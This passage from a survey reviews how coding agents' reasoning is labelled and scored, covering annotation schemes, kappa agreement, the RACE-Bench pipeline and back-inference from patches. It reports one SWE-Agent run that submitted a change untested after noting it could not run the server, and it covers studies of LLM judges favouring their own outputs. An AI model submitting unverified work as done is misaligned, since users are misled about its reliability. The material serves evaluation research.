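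The labels capture differences between these tasks. Understanding, design, planning and verification appeared in that order, sometimes with other actions in between, in 91.4% of R1-0528's chains on code generation and 17.0% of its chains on the other tasks. A simple classifier given only features of the label sequences identified R1-0528's task 86% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Huang and colleagues developed six categories: sensemaking, diagnosis and localization, strategy formation, verification, revision and repair, and closure. They read 12 chains of thought in each of four rounds and finalized the list once they found no recurring pattern that needed a new category.

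In all three studies, the models answered a single prompt and could not search a project or run a test. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) categorized agent behavior instead, but they took their categories from 565 descriptions in research papers rather than from logs. Their scheme has 10 actions, divided into 46 sub-actions and 120 narrower categories.

### Merging five agents into one workflow graph

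In *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) studied five agents (AutoCodeRover, Agentless, SWE-Agent, OpenHands and MASAI) on 500 bug-fixing tasks. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write a one-line summary of each step, without starting from a list of categories. In one AutoCodeRover run, Claude summarized the first step as "Define agent role as software developer" and the fourth as "Formulate initial search strategy and request API calls". The first three steps were prompts from the framework and the fourth came from the model, so the summaries cover the framework's instructions as well as the model's decisions.

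Reviewers then corrected the summaries and merged similar steps by hand. If one agent searches the web and another calls an internal search function, both steps become a single node called "Special Commands/APIs". Arrows connect each node to the ones that can follow it, and each arrow is labeled with how many of the five agents make that transition. The graph runs from understanding the project, through gathering context, to patching and testing. Ceka and colleagues checked its nodes against each agent's source code and documentation.

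The three core components are localization (finding the code to change), patch generation, and reproduction testing (writing a test that triggers the reported bug). They were identified by counting the arrows that lead into each node. "Special Commands/APIs" has eight, "Provide Context" and "Select Important Classes/Funcs" have six each, "Filter Patches" has five, and "Edit Snippet" has four. These counts partly reflect how the reviewers merged steps, since a node that combines several tools also combines their incoming arrows.

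The agents share these components but order their steps differently. In the graph, no transition is shared by more than three of the five agents. For example, MASAI writes its test early, while SWE-Agent and OpenHands wait until they have a patch. The graph is useful for comparing such designs, but it would not show whether an agent working on `tablekit` had thought about columns of zeros, because an agent could follow the same path either way.

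### One passage under different schemes

The full chain of thought from the `tablekit` example shows how much the labels depend on the scheme. The last column of the table lists the claim about the task in each part.

| Passage | Yin and colleagues' eight actions | Halim and colleagues' 15 actions | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| "write_csv goes through the columns one by one, so the skip belongs there." | solution design | control flow construction | the change belongs in `write_csv` |
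| "any(column) is the short check, but 0 is false in Python and a column of zeros would vanish." | verification | knowledge recall, edge case identification | `any(column)` would drop zeros |
| "Zeros are data." | verification (same span) | constraint identification | columns of zeros must stay |
| "Could filter inside the Table class instead; no, that changes every other export." | solution design | solution comparison | the Table class is the wrong place |
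| "The library must already define 'missing' somewhere. Find that and reuse it." | implementation planning | no clear match | reuse the library's own rule |

The eight-action scheme divides the passage into four spans, one of which is verification. The 15-action scheme gives it five labels and leaves the end unlabeled. Under Huang and colleagues' rules, the passage is a single segment because it has no blank lines and is shorter than 220 tokens. That segment would probably be labeled strategy formation, so the data would not include the check that ruled out `any(column)`. Verification would then account for none of the passage's labels, compared with a quarter under the eight-action scheme.

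Annotators can also disagree within a scheme. "Zeros are data" could reasonably count as problem understanding in the eight-action scheme, which would add a fifth span.

### Labels assigned by a model

Labelling large collections by hand takes too long, so many researchers use a model. Yin and colleagues give their model the category definitions with examples, guidelines on where to end a span, and priority rules for ambiguous cases. *Failure as a Process* (2026) studied 1,794 runs by command-line agents. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels with supporting evidence, and two people reviewed each run and made the final decisions.

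TraceProbe, the rule-based log converter described earlier, also has an optional set of more than thirty tags that a model assigns. These tags can distinguish, for example, finding a bug's root cause from testing a hypothesis about it. Shu and colleagues keep them separate from the labels assigned by fixed rules because the tags may change with a different model or prompt, or if the provider changes the model's behavior.

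Only two of TraceProbe's ten single-run warning signs use the tags. One flags a run that keeps switching between the same two phases of work, such as debugging and implementation. This pattern appeared in 29.6% of failed runs and 23.4% of resolved ones. Shu and colleagues treat tag-based results as exploratory and base their main claims on the fixed rules. GPT-5.4, the model that assigned the tags, also powered two of the study's five configurations, so anyone comparing tags would need to check that it labels its own runs and other models' runs equally well.

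### Measuring agreement with kappa

Researchers usually test labels by having two annotators apply them to the same text. For example, each annotator might label the same 100 segments as planning or verifying. The researchers then calculate Cohen's kappa from the observed agreement, pₒ, and the agreement expected by chance, pₑ.

| | B: planning | B: verifying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: planning | 45 | 15 | 60 |
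| A: verifying | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 35 segments, so pₒ = 0.80. If each had assigned labels at random but kept the same totals, they would both have chosen planning for 0.60 × 0.50 = 30% of segments and verifying for 0.40 × 0.50 = 20%. That makes pₑ = 0.50, and κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

Kappa can be much lower for the same raw agreement if one category is rare. Suppose A and B each label 90 segments as planning and 10 as verifying, but never choose verifying for the same segment. They still agree on 80 segments, all of them planning. Chance agreement is now 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82, so κ is about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. A reader who saw only the 80% agreement would not know that the verifying label is useless.

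Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two annotators by counting the pairs of judgments that agree. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software design tasks, uses it for sets of nine judgments. If eight of the nine match, 28 of the 36 possible pairs agree, compared with 16 if the judgments split five to four.

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) used GPT-5 to sort spans into eight reasoning operations, and people labelled 84 of the same spans. The published figures for this and the other schemes come from quite different tests.

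| Source | Text labelled | Annotators compared | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | random subset of chains of thought | people and a model | 0.816 |
| Halim and colleagues | 425 chains of thought | two people | 0.705 |
| Huang and colleagues, validation | 92 segments | three people | 0.790 (Fleiss) |
| Huang and colleagues, main sample | 3,943 segments | two people | 0.57 |
| Gao and colleagues | 20 sentences from research papers | two people | 0.87 for actions, 0.72 for sub-actions |
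| *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* | 84 spans | several people | 0.666 (Fleiss) |
| *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* | 84 spans | a model and the human majority | 0.715 |
| *Failure as a Process* | agent runs | two people revising a model's draft | 0.78 to 0.94 |

The two figures from Huang and colleagues are the most informative because they come from nearly the same rules. The annotators clarified the rules after the validation round, yet they agreed on only 68.6% of segments in the main sample. The validation texts were much shorter, with about 12 segments each compared with 38 in the main sample. Length may not explain the whole drop, because the two rounds also used different versions of kappa and different numbers of annotators. Still, the validation figure alone would have made the labels look more reliable than they were.

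The highest figures in the table also have caveats. Gao and colleagues' test doesn't measure how well people agree on an agent's own text, which is usually messier than a sentence from a paper. In *Failure as a Process*, both reviewers saw the same draft, which may have made their answers more alike. Ceka and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.81, but it measures agreement on how closely an agent's patch resembles the developers' patch, not agreement on the workflow graph.

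Kappa also requires both annotators to label the same units. It doesn't measure whether they would have divided the text in the same places, which matters for schemes based on spans.

### Categories of activity and categories of content

Most of these schemes label activities, such as planning or checking. Others label content, meaning the reasoning's claims about the task. RACE-Bench uses five content categories, including the goal, the relevant files and the implementation steps.

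Activity labels need no reference solution, so researchers can apply them to any task, but they don't show whether the reasoning is right. Suppose one agent plans to use `any(column)` and another plans to use `is_missing`. Both passages would be labeled solution design, even though only the second plan would pass the tests. Content labels can distinguish the plans because a scorer can compare each one with the reference solution.

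Content labels can miss how an agent reached its conclusion. An agent that tested `any(column)` against a column of zeros and one that happened to choose `is_missing` on the first try may end up with the same files and steps.

Gao and colleagues give an example of what activity labels can catch. In a SWE-Agent run on the Django project, the agent concluded that its changes had been applied and said that testing them would be prudent. It then noted that it could not run a Django server, and submitted anyway. A record of the commands would show only an edit and a submission. In a follow-up on 32 runs, an agent recognised such a limit and then submitted in four of the 16 unresolved runs and one of the 16 resolved runs. These numbers are too small to establish a link with failure, but the labels helped identify runs worth reading.

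A comparison should not combine the two kinds of category in one total, because they measure different things. For example, an agent's reasoning can cover every relevant file without including any verification.

### Summaries, long texts and unfamiliar agents

The studies by Yin, Halim, Huang and their colleagues all measured agreement on full chains of thought from open-weight models. Halim and colleagues left out OpenAI's o-series because its reasoning was not accessible. The kappas from these studies may not hold for the summaries that hosted models return. In the `tablekit` example, the hosted agent's summary mentioned only the search for an existing definition of missing values. Two annotators would probably agree that this is planning, so kappa could be higher than on the full text. But their labels would miss the verification the agent did when it checked `any(column)` and rejected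 it.

Summaries can also remove the words that some methods depend on. Huang and colleagues' rule splits long segments at words like "Wait", and *ReasonOps* (2026), which finds seven types of reasoning automatically, relies on the words that open sentences. Researchers could measure this effect by labelling an open-weight model's chains of thought before and after summarising them.

Longer texts also tend to get more labels. Yin and colleagues had three models judge whether each chain of thought was consistent and progressed towards a solution, and people decided the unclear cases. For R1-0528, the chains judged invalid averaged 6,609 tokens and 25.0 labels, and the valid ones averaged 3,690 tokens and 18.6 labels. The invalid chains were 79% longer but had only 34% more labels, so they would appear to contain more reasoning by raw count but less by count per token. Comparing each category's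 share of all labels avoids both problems, provided that the text is complete.

Category shares can also mislead if the text is incomplete. Gao and colleagues label both thoughts and actions, so hiding an agent's thoughts would raise its executing share even if the agent acted the same way. They found that executing made up 29.5% of SWE-Agent's labels and 17.3% of those for another coding agent, HyperAgent. They note that differences in workflow and in the sampled tasks may affect how much reasoning each record contains relative to tool use.

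Recording only whether an action appears is also sensitive to the length of the reasoning. Halim and colleagues found that four actions, including solution comparison and edge case identification, each appeared in 15–46% of DeepSeek-R1-7B's chains of thought but in over 80% of those from the Qwen3 models and QwQ-32B. They suggest that differences in training explain the gap. Length could also contribute if DeepSeek's chains were shorter, because they would have had fewer chances to include each action.

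A scheme may also lack a category that another kind of agent or task needs. In Huang and colleagues' sample, diagnosis and localization made up 46.1% of the segments from bug fixing and none of those from code generation. A scheme built only on code generation would have had no category for the most common kind of reasoning in bug fixing. Halim and colleagues found a smaller gap when they tested their scheme on new text. They used the label "Pending" for whatever the annotators couldn't classify, which led them to add the style check category.

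Gaps in the scheme are harder to notice if annotators must always choose a category. At the end of the `tablekit` passage, the agent decides to search the project. This doesn't clearly fit any of Halim and colleagues' actions, because their models had no project to search. An annotating model that had to choose a label would probably choose planning, which would hide the poor fit.

Broad leftover categories can also distort measurements. Yin and colleagues calculate a "closure share" by combining auxiliary statements, verification and code construction. It averaged 0.414 in R1-0528's valid chains and 0.241 in its invalid ones. If an agent's remarks about opening files or waiting for tests were classed as auxiliary, its closure share would rise without any more verification or code construction. Putting such remarks in a separate "other" category, and reporting that category's share for each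 agent, would show where a scheme fits badly.

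## How RACE-Bench turns three agents' records into comparable scores

Liu and colleagues scored the reasoning of AutoCodeRover, TraeAgent and mini-SWE-agent by having DeepSeek V3.2, which also drove the agents, summarise each run in a common format. They then added information from the agent's patch and compared the result with the benchmark's reference.

### How the reference is built

The reference and the agent's summary have the same five reasoning modules.

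| Module | Content | Reference for `tablekit` |
|---|---|---|
| Concept explanations | meanings of specialised terms in the request | a missing value is an absent one, so zero is not missing |
| Goal expectation | short summary of the behavior the user wants | `write_csv` can leave out columns that contain no data |
| Relevant files | files to add or change | `writer.py`, `columns.py`, `CHANGES.md` and a test file |
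| Specific tasks | functions and methods to add, change or delete, with the purpose of each | change `write_csv`; add `is_empty_column` |
| Task steps | essential changes in behavior, in order | add the option; reuse the library's rule for missing values |

DeepSeek writes the concept explanations and the goal from the request, the project's README and any hints from the developers' discussion. Its instructions forbid details of the code. An agent can therefore match these two modules without guessing how the developers designed their solution.

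The relevant files come from the gold patch and its tests. To find out which code files matter, Liu and colleagues remove the gold patch's changes to one file at a time and rerun the tests. If a test fails, they label the file a "necessary code file". Otherwise, they label it an "other file". Without the changes to `writer.py`, `write_csv` has no `drop_empty` option and the new test crashes. Without the changes to `columns.py`, `write_csv` calls a function that doesn't exist. Every test still passes without the note in `CHANGES.md`, so it is an "other file".

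This test identifies what the gold patch needs, which can be more than the feature needs. An agent could put the check for empty columns in `writer.py` and pass every test without touching `columns.py`. The reference would still list `columns.py` as necessary.

For the specific tasks, a program parses the changed files and lists every function and method that the gold patch adds, changes or deletes. DeepSeek describes the purpose of each one, reads the fail-to-pass tests, and judges whether the feature could work without that change. A change can be classed as unnecessary more easily here than in the removal test. For example, DeepSeek might judge `is_empty_column` unnecessary because the check would fit inside `write_csv`, even though the removal test has already classed its file as necessary.

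DeepSeek then condenses the necessary tasks into steps. Each step has one of five types: it adds a new capability, reuses existing behavior, changes existing behavior, retires or replaces old behavior, or enforces a constraint or edge case. DeepSeek must choose the smallest set of steps that covers the gold patch and link each step to at least one task.

The resulting references are short. Those for a sample of 100 benchmark tasks contained 185 specific tasks and 256 steps, or about 1.9 and 2.6 per benchmark task. Missing one step therefore often lowers an agent's recall on a benchmark task by a third or a half.

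### Checking the references

GPT-5.2 audited the references for 580 candidate tasks and rejected 52, which left the final 528. Two of the researchers then inspected 50 accepted and 50 rejected references and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 96 of the 100.

The result shows that GPT-5.2 usually accepts and rejects the same references as these two people. It is less precise about how many faulty references remain, because the sample covered nearly all the rejected references but less than a tenth of the accepted ones. About 8% of the benchmark's references would have a fault that GPT-5.2 missed if all four disagreements concerned accepted references, but the sample would contain no such faults if they all concerned rejected ones.

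Two reviewers separately checked, for 100 tasks, whether an agent could have worked out the reference from the request and the fail-to-pass tests, which are all it sees at the start. They found support for 174 of the 185 specific tasks and 251 of the 256 steps in the references. The check matters because a reference drawn from the gold patch could penalise agents for not guessing arbitrary choices.

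The reviewers also found that the reference lacked six specific tasks and two steps that the request required. These gaps affected eight of the 100 benchmark tasks. An agent that correctly included a missing item would get a higher over-prediction score.

### From an agent's record to a structured account

The summariser, DeepSeek V3.2, reads the exchange between the framework and the model and fills in the five modules. If a mini-SWE-agent run on `tablekit` contained the thought "The library must already define 'missing' somewhere. Find that and reuse it", the summariser could record it as a step of type "reuse existing semantics". It can do the same with AutoCodeRover's search phase, so Liu and colleagues don't need a separate parser for each framework's reasoning. However, the summariser may leave something out or record a passing idea as a firm decision.

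If the agent's patch applies to the project without errors, RACE-Bench extracts files, tasks and steps from it, using the same procedure as for the gold patch, and adds them to the summary. The scores for these three modules therefore reflect both what the agent wrote and what it changed. The patch adds nothing to the concept explanations or the goal. Because runs without a usable patch lack these additions, Liu and colleagues also report results for failed runs that exclude them.

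The scorer then matches the two accounts. It uses exact rules where it can:

- A changed or deleted function matches only if its name and location are the same in both accounts.
- A new function can match in the same way. If it doesn't, DeepSeek compares the stated purposes and decides whether the two functions do the same job.
- A step can match only a reference step of the same type that shares at least one specific task with it. DeepSeek then judges whether the agent's step covers the reference step's intent.

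For files, tasks and steps, the scores are

recall = (necessary reference items that the agent covers) / (all necessary reference items)

over-prediction = (agent's items that the reference does not contain) / (all of the agent's items).

Over-prediction is 1 minus precision, a more common measure, so an over-prediction of 0.25 means a precision of 0.75. DeepSeek scores the goal out of 10. Concepts get a recall score and an accuracy score. Accuracy is the share of the agent's explanations that agree with the reference.

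### Scoring two patches for the example task

Suppose agent A writes a small helper, `_has_data`, in `writer.py`. The helper uses `is_missing`, and the patch passes every test. Agent B uses `any(column)` and changes the Table class so that it hides empty columns everywhere. Its patch fails because it drops columns of zeros and alters other exports. Suppose also that DeepSeek has marked both tasks in the reference as necessary.

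| | Reference | Agent A (passes) | Agent B (fails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | `writer.py`, `columns.py` | `writer.py` | `writer.py`, `table.py` |
| File recall, over-prediction | | 1/2, 0/1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Tasks | change `write_csv`; add `is_empty_column` | change `write_csv`; add `_has_data` | change `write_csv`; change `Table.columns` |
| Task recall, over-prediction | | 2/2, 0/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
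| Steps | new capability: add the option; reuse semantics: apply `is_missing` | new capability: add the option; edge case: keep columns of zeros | new capability: add the option; change semantics: hide empty columns |
| Step recall, over-prediction | | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Agent A gets full marks for tasks because its helper is new. DeepSeek would probably match `_has_data` with `is_empty_column` because they serve the same purpose, despite their different names and locations. If A had put the check directly inside `write_csv`, it would have had no second function to match, and its task recall would have fallen to 1/2.

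The step scores don't distinguish the working patch from the broken one. Agent A reused the library's rule, but its step has the type "edge case" and the reference step has "reuse semantics", so the scorer rules out a match before DeepSeek compares what the steps mean.

### Results on the full benchmark

The table gives averages over all 528 runs of each agent.

| | AutoCodeRover | TraeAgent | mini-SWE-agent |
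|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved rate | 28.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Patches that apply | 96.2% | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| Goal score (out of 10) | 9.34 | 9.51 | 9.25 |
| File recall | 0.840 | 0.746 | 0.890 |
| Task recall | 0.675 | 0.607 | 0.751 |
| Step recall | 0.397 | 0.340 | 0.445 |
| File over-prediction | 0.067 | 0.420 | 0.049 |
| Task over-prediction | 0.255 | 0.334 | 0.208 |
| Step over-prediction | 0.579 | 0.652 | 0.584 |

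All three agents score above 9 for the goal, although they almost never explain a concept. The score hardly differs between successful and failed runs. For mini-SWE-agent, it averages 9.26 both in successful runs and in runs whose patch applied but failed a test. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents understand what users want and struggle later, when they plan the change.

The goal scores may also be high because the record contains the request itself. The summariser could state the goal well from the request alone, even if the agent had misread it. One test would be to give the summariser only the request. If its summaries still scored about 9, the goal score would be weak evidence of how well the agents understood the request.

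Every agent's recall falls from files to tasks to steps. Liu and colleagues call this a waterfall and attribute it to how hard it is to turn a goal into a detailed plan. But matching also becomes stricter at each stage. A file matches if it has the right path, while a step must have the right type, share a task and receive a favourable judgment from DeepSeek.

The successful runs suggest that strict matching explains much of the drop. Their patches work, yet their step recall averages only 0.52 to 0.57, and 45% to 54% of their steps have no match in the reference. Running the gold patch through the pipeline as if an agent had submitted it could measure this effect, because a step recall well below 1 would have to come from the pipeline.

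Comparing successful and failed runs avoids part of this problem, because the same rules apply to both.

| | AutoCodeRover | TraeAgent | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| File recall, successful runs | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.954 |
| File recall, patch applied but failed | 0.814 | 0.640 | 0.747 |
| Step recall, successful runs | 0.565 | 0.515 | 0.527 |
| Step recall, patch applied but failed | 0.329 | 0.214 | 0.281 |

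Across files, tasks and steps, recall was on average 35.7% lower in the failed runs and over-prediction was 94.1% higher. These figures are averages of nine relative changes, one for each combination of agent and module, so a small absolute change can affect them a lot. For example, AutoCodeRover's file over-prediction rose from 0.034 to 0.084, a change of five percentage points that counts as a 147% increase.

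Some of the link between recall and success comes from how the benchmark defines a necessary file. A file is necessary in the reference if the gold patch fails without it, so an agent that doesn't change that file will often fail a test and lose recall for the same reason.

AutoCodeRover resolves the fewest tasks but has the highest recall among failed runs, probably because its failures include many easier tasks that the other agents solved. It had 356 patches that applied but failed, compared with 136 for mini-SWE-agent. Comparing the agents only on tasks that all of them failed would remove the difference in which tasks are compared.

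About 42% of the files in TraeAgent's accounts are irrelevant according to the reference, compared with less than 7% for each of the other two agents. Even in TraeAgent's successful runs, the share is 32%. Its patches also apply less often, but Liu and colleagues trace many of those failures to runs that hung after the agent opened an interactive Python session or a file viewer that waited for a keypress.

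RACE-Bench also tries to use its scores to improve TraeAgent. The agent had low file recall in failed runs, and a reading of those runs showed that it often began editing as soon as it had one plausible file. An added stage makes the agent list candidate files before it edits anything. On 16 tasks where it had missed files, average file recall rose from 0.496 to 0.565, and it solved four of them. But it then failed some of ten tasks that it had solved before, mainly because it got stuck in long exchanges. The file score therefore pointed to a real weakness, but this trial is too small to show that the extra stage helps overall.

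### Results with other models

Liu and colleagues built RACE-Bench Lite, a subset of 100 tasks, to test other models at a lower cost. They searched for a subset on which the three agents with DeepSeek had nearly the same resolved rates and patch apply rates as on the full benchmark. Because they selected the subset for this match, the match doesn't guarantee that the subset is equally representative for other models.

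| Resolved rate on 100 tasks | DeepSeek V3.2 | GLM-4.7 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCodeRover | 29% | 19% | 37% |
| TraeAgent | 52% | 72% | 77% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 71% | 79% | 71% |

Mini-SWE-agent resolves the most tasks with DeepSeek and GLM, but TraeAgent resolves the most with GPT-5.2. AutoCodeRover comes last with all three models, and its best result is well below the worst result of either other agent. Liu and colleagues infer that a framework limits what a better model can achieve. The data support this for AutoCodeRover. For mini-SWE-agent, the difference between 71% and 79% could be chance, because each agent attempted only 100 tasks, once each.

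The reasoning scores from these runs are less reliable because they cover only runs whose patch applied but failed. With GPT-5.2, 90 of TraeAgent's patches applied and 77 of those passed, so its file over-prediction score of 0.000 is an average over 13 runs. With DeepSeek, the score is 0.415, averaged over 28 runs that may be on different tasks. The small samples and the possible difference in tasks weaken Liu and colleagues' inference from these scores that GPT-5.2 avoids unnecessary exploration.

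### Checking the scores

Two of the researchers reviewed the automatic evaluations of 100 agent runs. They counted an evaluation as correct if both the reference and the agent's record supported its matches and scores, and they found 97 correct.

This check covers more of the pipeline than the audit of the references, because it can also catch errors by the summariser, which could show up as matches that the record doesn't support. The check has three limits. The reviewers judged finished evaluations instead of scoring the runs from scratch, which tends to produce higher agreement. They also took the reference as given, so they would count an evaluation as correct even if it gave a valid solution a low score for differing from the reference. Finally, three errors are too few to show whether mistakes favour a particular agent or model. If the 100 runs were a random sample, the true error rate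 could plausibly be between 0.6% and 8.5%.

The check also used a single set of prompts. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of models as judges of generated code, code repairs and tests, found that the judges were often accurate but that their decisions changed with the prompt. Rescoring the same runs with reworded prompts would show whether the differences between the three agents are larger than those caused by the wording.

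### Does DeepSeek favour DeepSeek?

In the main experiment, the agents run on DeepSeek, which also writes much of the reference, summarises the records and judges the matches. If it is biased towards text from its own model family, the scores could be too high.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models choose between pairs of answers that two other models had rated as equally good. DeepSeek V3.2 chose its own answer in both presentation orders 56.6% of the time. In similar pairs written entirely by other models, it chose a given answer in both orders 34.1% of the time. The difference of about 23 points was the second largest in the study. DeepSeek-V3-0324, an earlier release, showed almost no preference for its own answers, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 tended to prefer other models' answers, so a result for one DeepSeek model may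 not hold for another. Only 3% of the prompts involved writing code.

Choosing the better of two answers also differs from checking items one at a time, as RACE-Bench does. The closest test of item-by-item judging is *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), in which judges read a program and decided whether it would pass each of a set of unit tests. Running the tests showed which verdicts were wrong. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as code from unrelated models, and about 12 times as likely to wrongly pass code from another OpenAI model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the ratios were 1.8 and 1.6, and a few judges showed no preference. DeepSeek was not among them. In a related experiment on following instructions, the bias was much weaker in item-by-item judging than in pairwise choices.

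Newer models still have this problem. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), all eight judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, ranked their own medical answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. The judges were not told who had written each answer. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) tested four judges on customer complaints, and each one, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, favoured its own family's output most.

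Other researchers think that much of the measured bias has different causes. Roytburg, Bozoukov and Nguyen (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reproduced four well-known studies and found that uncertainty on hard questions accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference on average. A judge that can't tell which answer is right will sometimes pick its own wrong answer by chance. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style as a factor. Their models picked story elements from a fixed list, and ten models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rated the selections. The models no longer favoured their own selections after the researchers controlled for quality and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores.

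These findings fit together if judges mainly respond to familiar wording. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found support for this in four open-weight model families. Judges from the same family as the model that wrote an answer gave it 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did, even though no judge was given its own writing. Controlling for how predictable each text was to the judge reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

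Wording should matter less in RACE-Bench, because the judge reads DeepSeek's summaries of every agent's reasoning instead of the original text. DeepSeek also wrote most of the descriptions in the reference, so even the reasoning of an agent running on GPT-5.2 is compared with them in DeepSeek's words. Any advantage for DeepSeek agents would more likely arise before judging, if the summariser captures their reasoning more completely than GPT's, or if they tend to divide a task in the same way as the DeepSeek model that wrote the reference.

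In the main comparison, all three agents use DeepSeek, so if the judge prefers DeepSeek's output, all their scores would probably rise and their ranking would stay much the same. Such a preference can't affect the scores for files and changed functions, because the scorer matches those by exact rules. The risk is greatest for goal and step scores in the comparison with GLM and GPT-5.2. DeepSeek had the highest goal score there with AutoCodeRover and TraeAgent, but GPT-5.2 had the highest with mini-SWE-agent (9.89 against 9.24). These scores come from small groups of failed runs, so they can't establish whether the judge favors DeepSeek.

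Using several judges from different model families would help. When Pombal and colleagues replaced GPT-5's verdicts with a majority vote of five models, the ratio for GPT-5's own code fell from about 20 to about 4. For RACE-Bench, a second family would need to summarise the records as well as judge the matches.

### One reference, many valid solutions

A feature request describes what the software should do, and developers can usually implement it in several ways. Scoring every agent against one accepted patch could therefore penalise good solutions, as it did with agent A.

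Liu and colleagues measured how often this happens in 457 successful runs on 100 tasks, each of which at least one agent had solved. Of these runs, 92.3% covered all the relevant files and 74.8% covered all the specific tasks. 127 runs (27.8%) passed the tests without fully matching the reference. GPT-5.5 classified 89 of the 127 (70.1%) as genuinely different solutions, often smaller than the developers' own. In one task from the pytest project, the developers changed the method that creates a test report so that it would accept timing data. The agent instead passed the data through an existing mechanism.

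On these figures, about one in five successful runs (89 of 457) loses recall because of a valid difference, though no person has checked GPT-5.5's classifications. The 27.8% figure for imperfect matches also seems to leave out the steps. If the other 72.2% of successful runs had matched every step, average step recall in successful runs would be at least 0.72, but on the full benchmark it is below 0.57 for each agent. Counting steps would make the share of imperfect matches much larger.

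Liu and colleagues accept the objection and say their scores measure alignment with one accepted solution, not correctness. This reading is reasonable for averages over many tasks, where unusual solutions affect every agent to some extent. It works less well for a single run, and it could mislead if one framework encourages smaller patches than another.

A benchmark can also use several references. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) builds its references from successful agent runs instead of the developers' patch. It labels each action as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration, and merges at least five successful runs of the same task into one graph. Runs that begin alike share a path until they diverge, so each complete path is a known way to solve the task. For `tablekit`, one branch could add a function to `columns.py` and another a helper to `writer.py`.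 A new run gets credit for following either branch, and no run is scored against a reference that includes it.

Sahoo and colleagues tested the method on OpenHands with eight models and 60 bug-fixing tasks. To choose how many runs to merge, they measured how often a randomly chosen passing run scored higher than a randomly chosen failing one. In a pilot, this was 74.9% with two runs in the reference and 77.7% with five. It rose again with six or more, but only because the harder tasks dropped out. On one task, they varied which runs they merged and in what order, and the choice of runs accounted for 64% of the variation in scores. Merging several runs makes the scores less dependent on one solution, but they still depend on which solutions were collected.

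The graph also leaves out some valid solutions. AgentLens rated 122 of 1,136 successful runs as "lucky", meaning they reached a working patch through a poor process. It classified 15 of those 122 as different but valid approaches.

AgentLens also builds its references from passing runs, so 13 of the 60 tasks got no reference because they had fewer than five. These are likely to be the hardest tasks, where a diagnosis would be most useful. A gold patch, by contrast, exists for every task. AgentLens also compares only actions, so it can't show whether an agent understood why zeros should stay.

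RACE-Bench could borrow the idea without changing its modules by extracting files, tasks and steps from several working patches, scoring each run against every resulting reference, and keeping the best match. With a second reference based on a patch that changes only `writer.py`, agent A's file recall would rise from 1/2 to 1/1, while agent B would still have an irrelevant file. Combining all the references into one long list would instead lower recall, since no agent would implement every alternative. Sahoo and colleagues tried a version of best-match scoring on whole runs, and it separated passing from failing runs slightly better than their merged graph did (80.5% against 76.6%).

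## What can be inferred from the final patch

A patch is available even when an agent hides all its reasoning, and RACE-Bench uses it to fill gaps in the agent's account. Its procedure, called back-inference, uses the changed code to derive the files, tasks and steps that the agent supposedly had in mind. Liu and colleagues argue that this approximates an agent's reasoning even when the agent doesn't report all of it. The accuracy of the approximation depends on how much of the reasoning is reflected in the code.

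### From code changes to steps

In the earlier scoring example, agent A passed the tests with a small helper in `writer.py`. Its patch might look like this:

```
--- a/tablekit/writer.py
+++ b/tablekit/writer.py
+from tablekit.values import is_missing
+
+def _has_data(column):
+    return any(not is_missing(v) for v in column)
+
-def write_csv(table, path):
+def write_csv(table, path, drop_empty=False):
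     columns = table.columns
+    if drop_empty:
+        columns = [c for c in columns if _has_data(c)]
```

Back-inference turns it into a structured account in four stages:

1. A program lists the changed files. There is one, `writer.py`.
2. The program parses that file and lists the functions that the patch adds, changes or deletes. `_has_data` is new and `write_csv` has changed.
3. DeepSeek reads the request and the code around each function, then describes the function's purpose. For `_has_data`, it might write "checks whether a column holds at least one value that is not missing".
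4. DeepSeek condenses these tasks into the smallest ordered set of steps and gives each a type. The result might be "add the option" (new capability) and "keep columns of zeros" (edge case).

The first two stages give the same result every time, but the results of the last two depend on the model and its prompt. A patch has no timestamps, so DeepSeek supplies the order of the steps. The patch doesn't show whether Agent A wrote the helper first or last.

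The third stage can also go wrong because DeepSeek receives only the code near the change. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) describes two patches to the Django project that both try to print the last two digits of a year. One uses `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]` and the other uses `'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)`. The first patch crashes because the file defines its own `format`, which expects a date, but the two look equivalent if `format` is read as Python's built-in function. A model judged them equivalent when it reasoned freely, and found the difference only when its prompt required it to trace what the code does in each test. Back-inference would probably give both patches the same file, function and purpose, and therefore the same scores.

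### What the patch records and what it loses

| Module | Observed in the patch | Inferred from it | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept explanations | not used | not used | what the agent took "missing" to mean |
| Goal expectation | not used | not used | how the agent understood the request |
| Relevant files | files the agent edited | that the agent thought they mattered | files it read and rejected |
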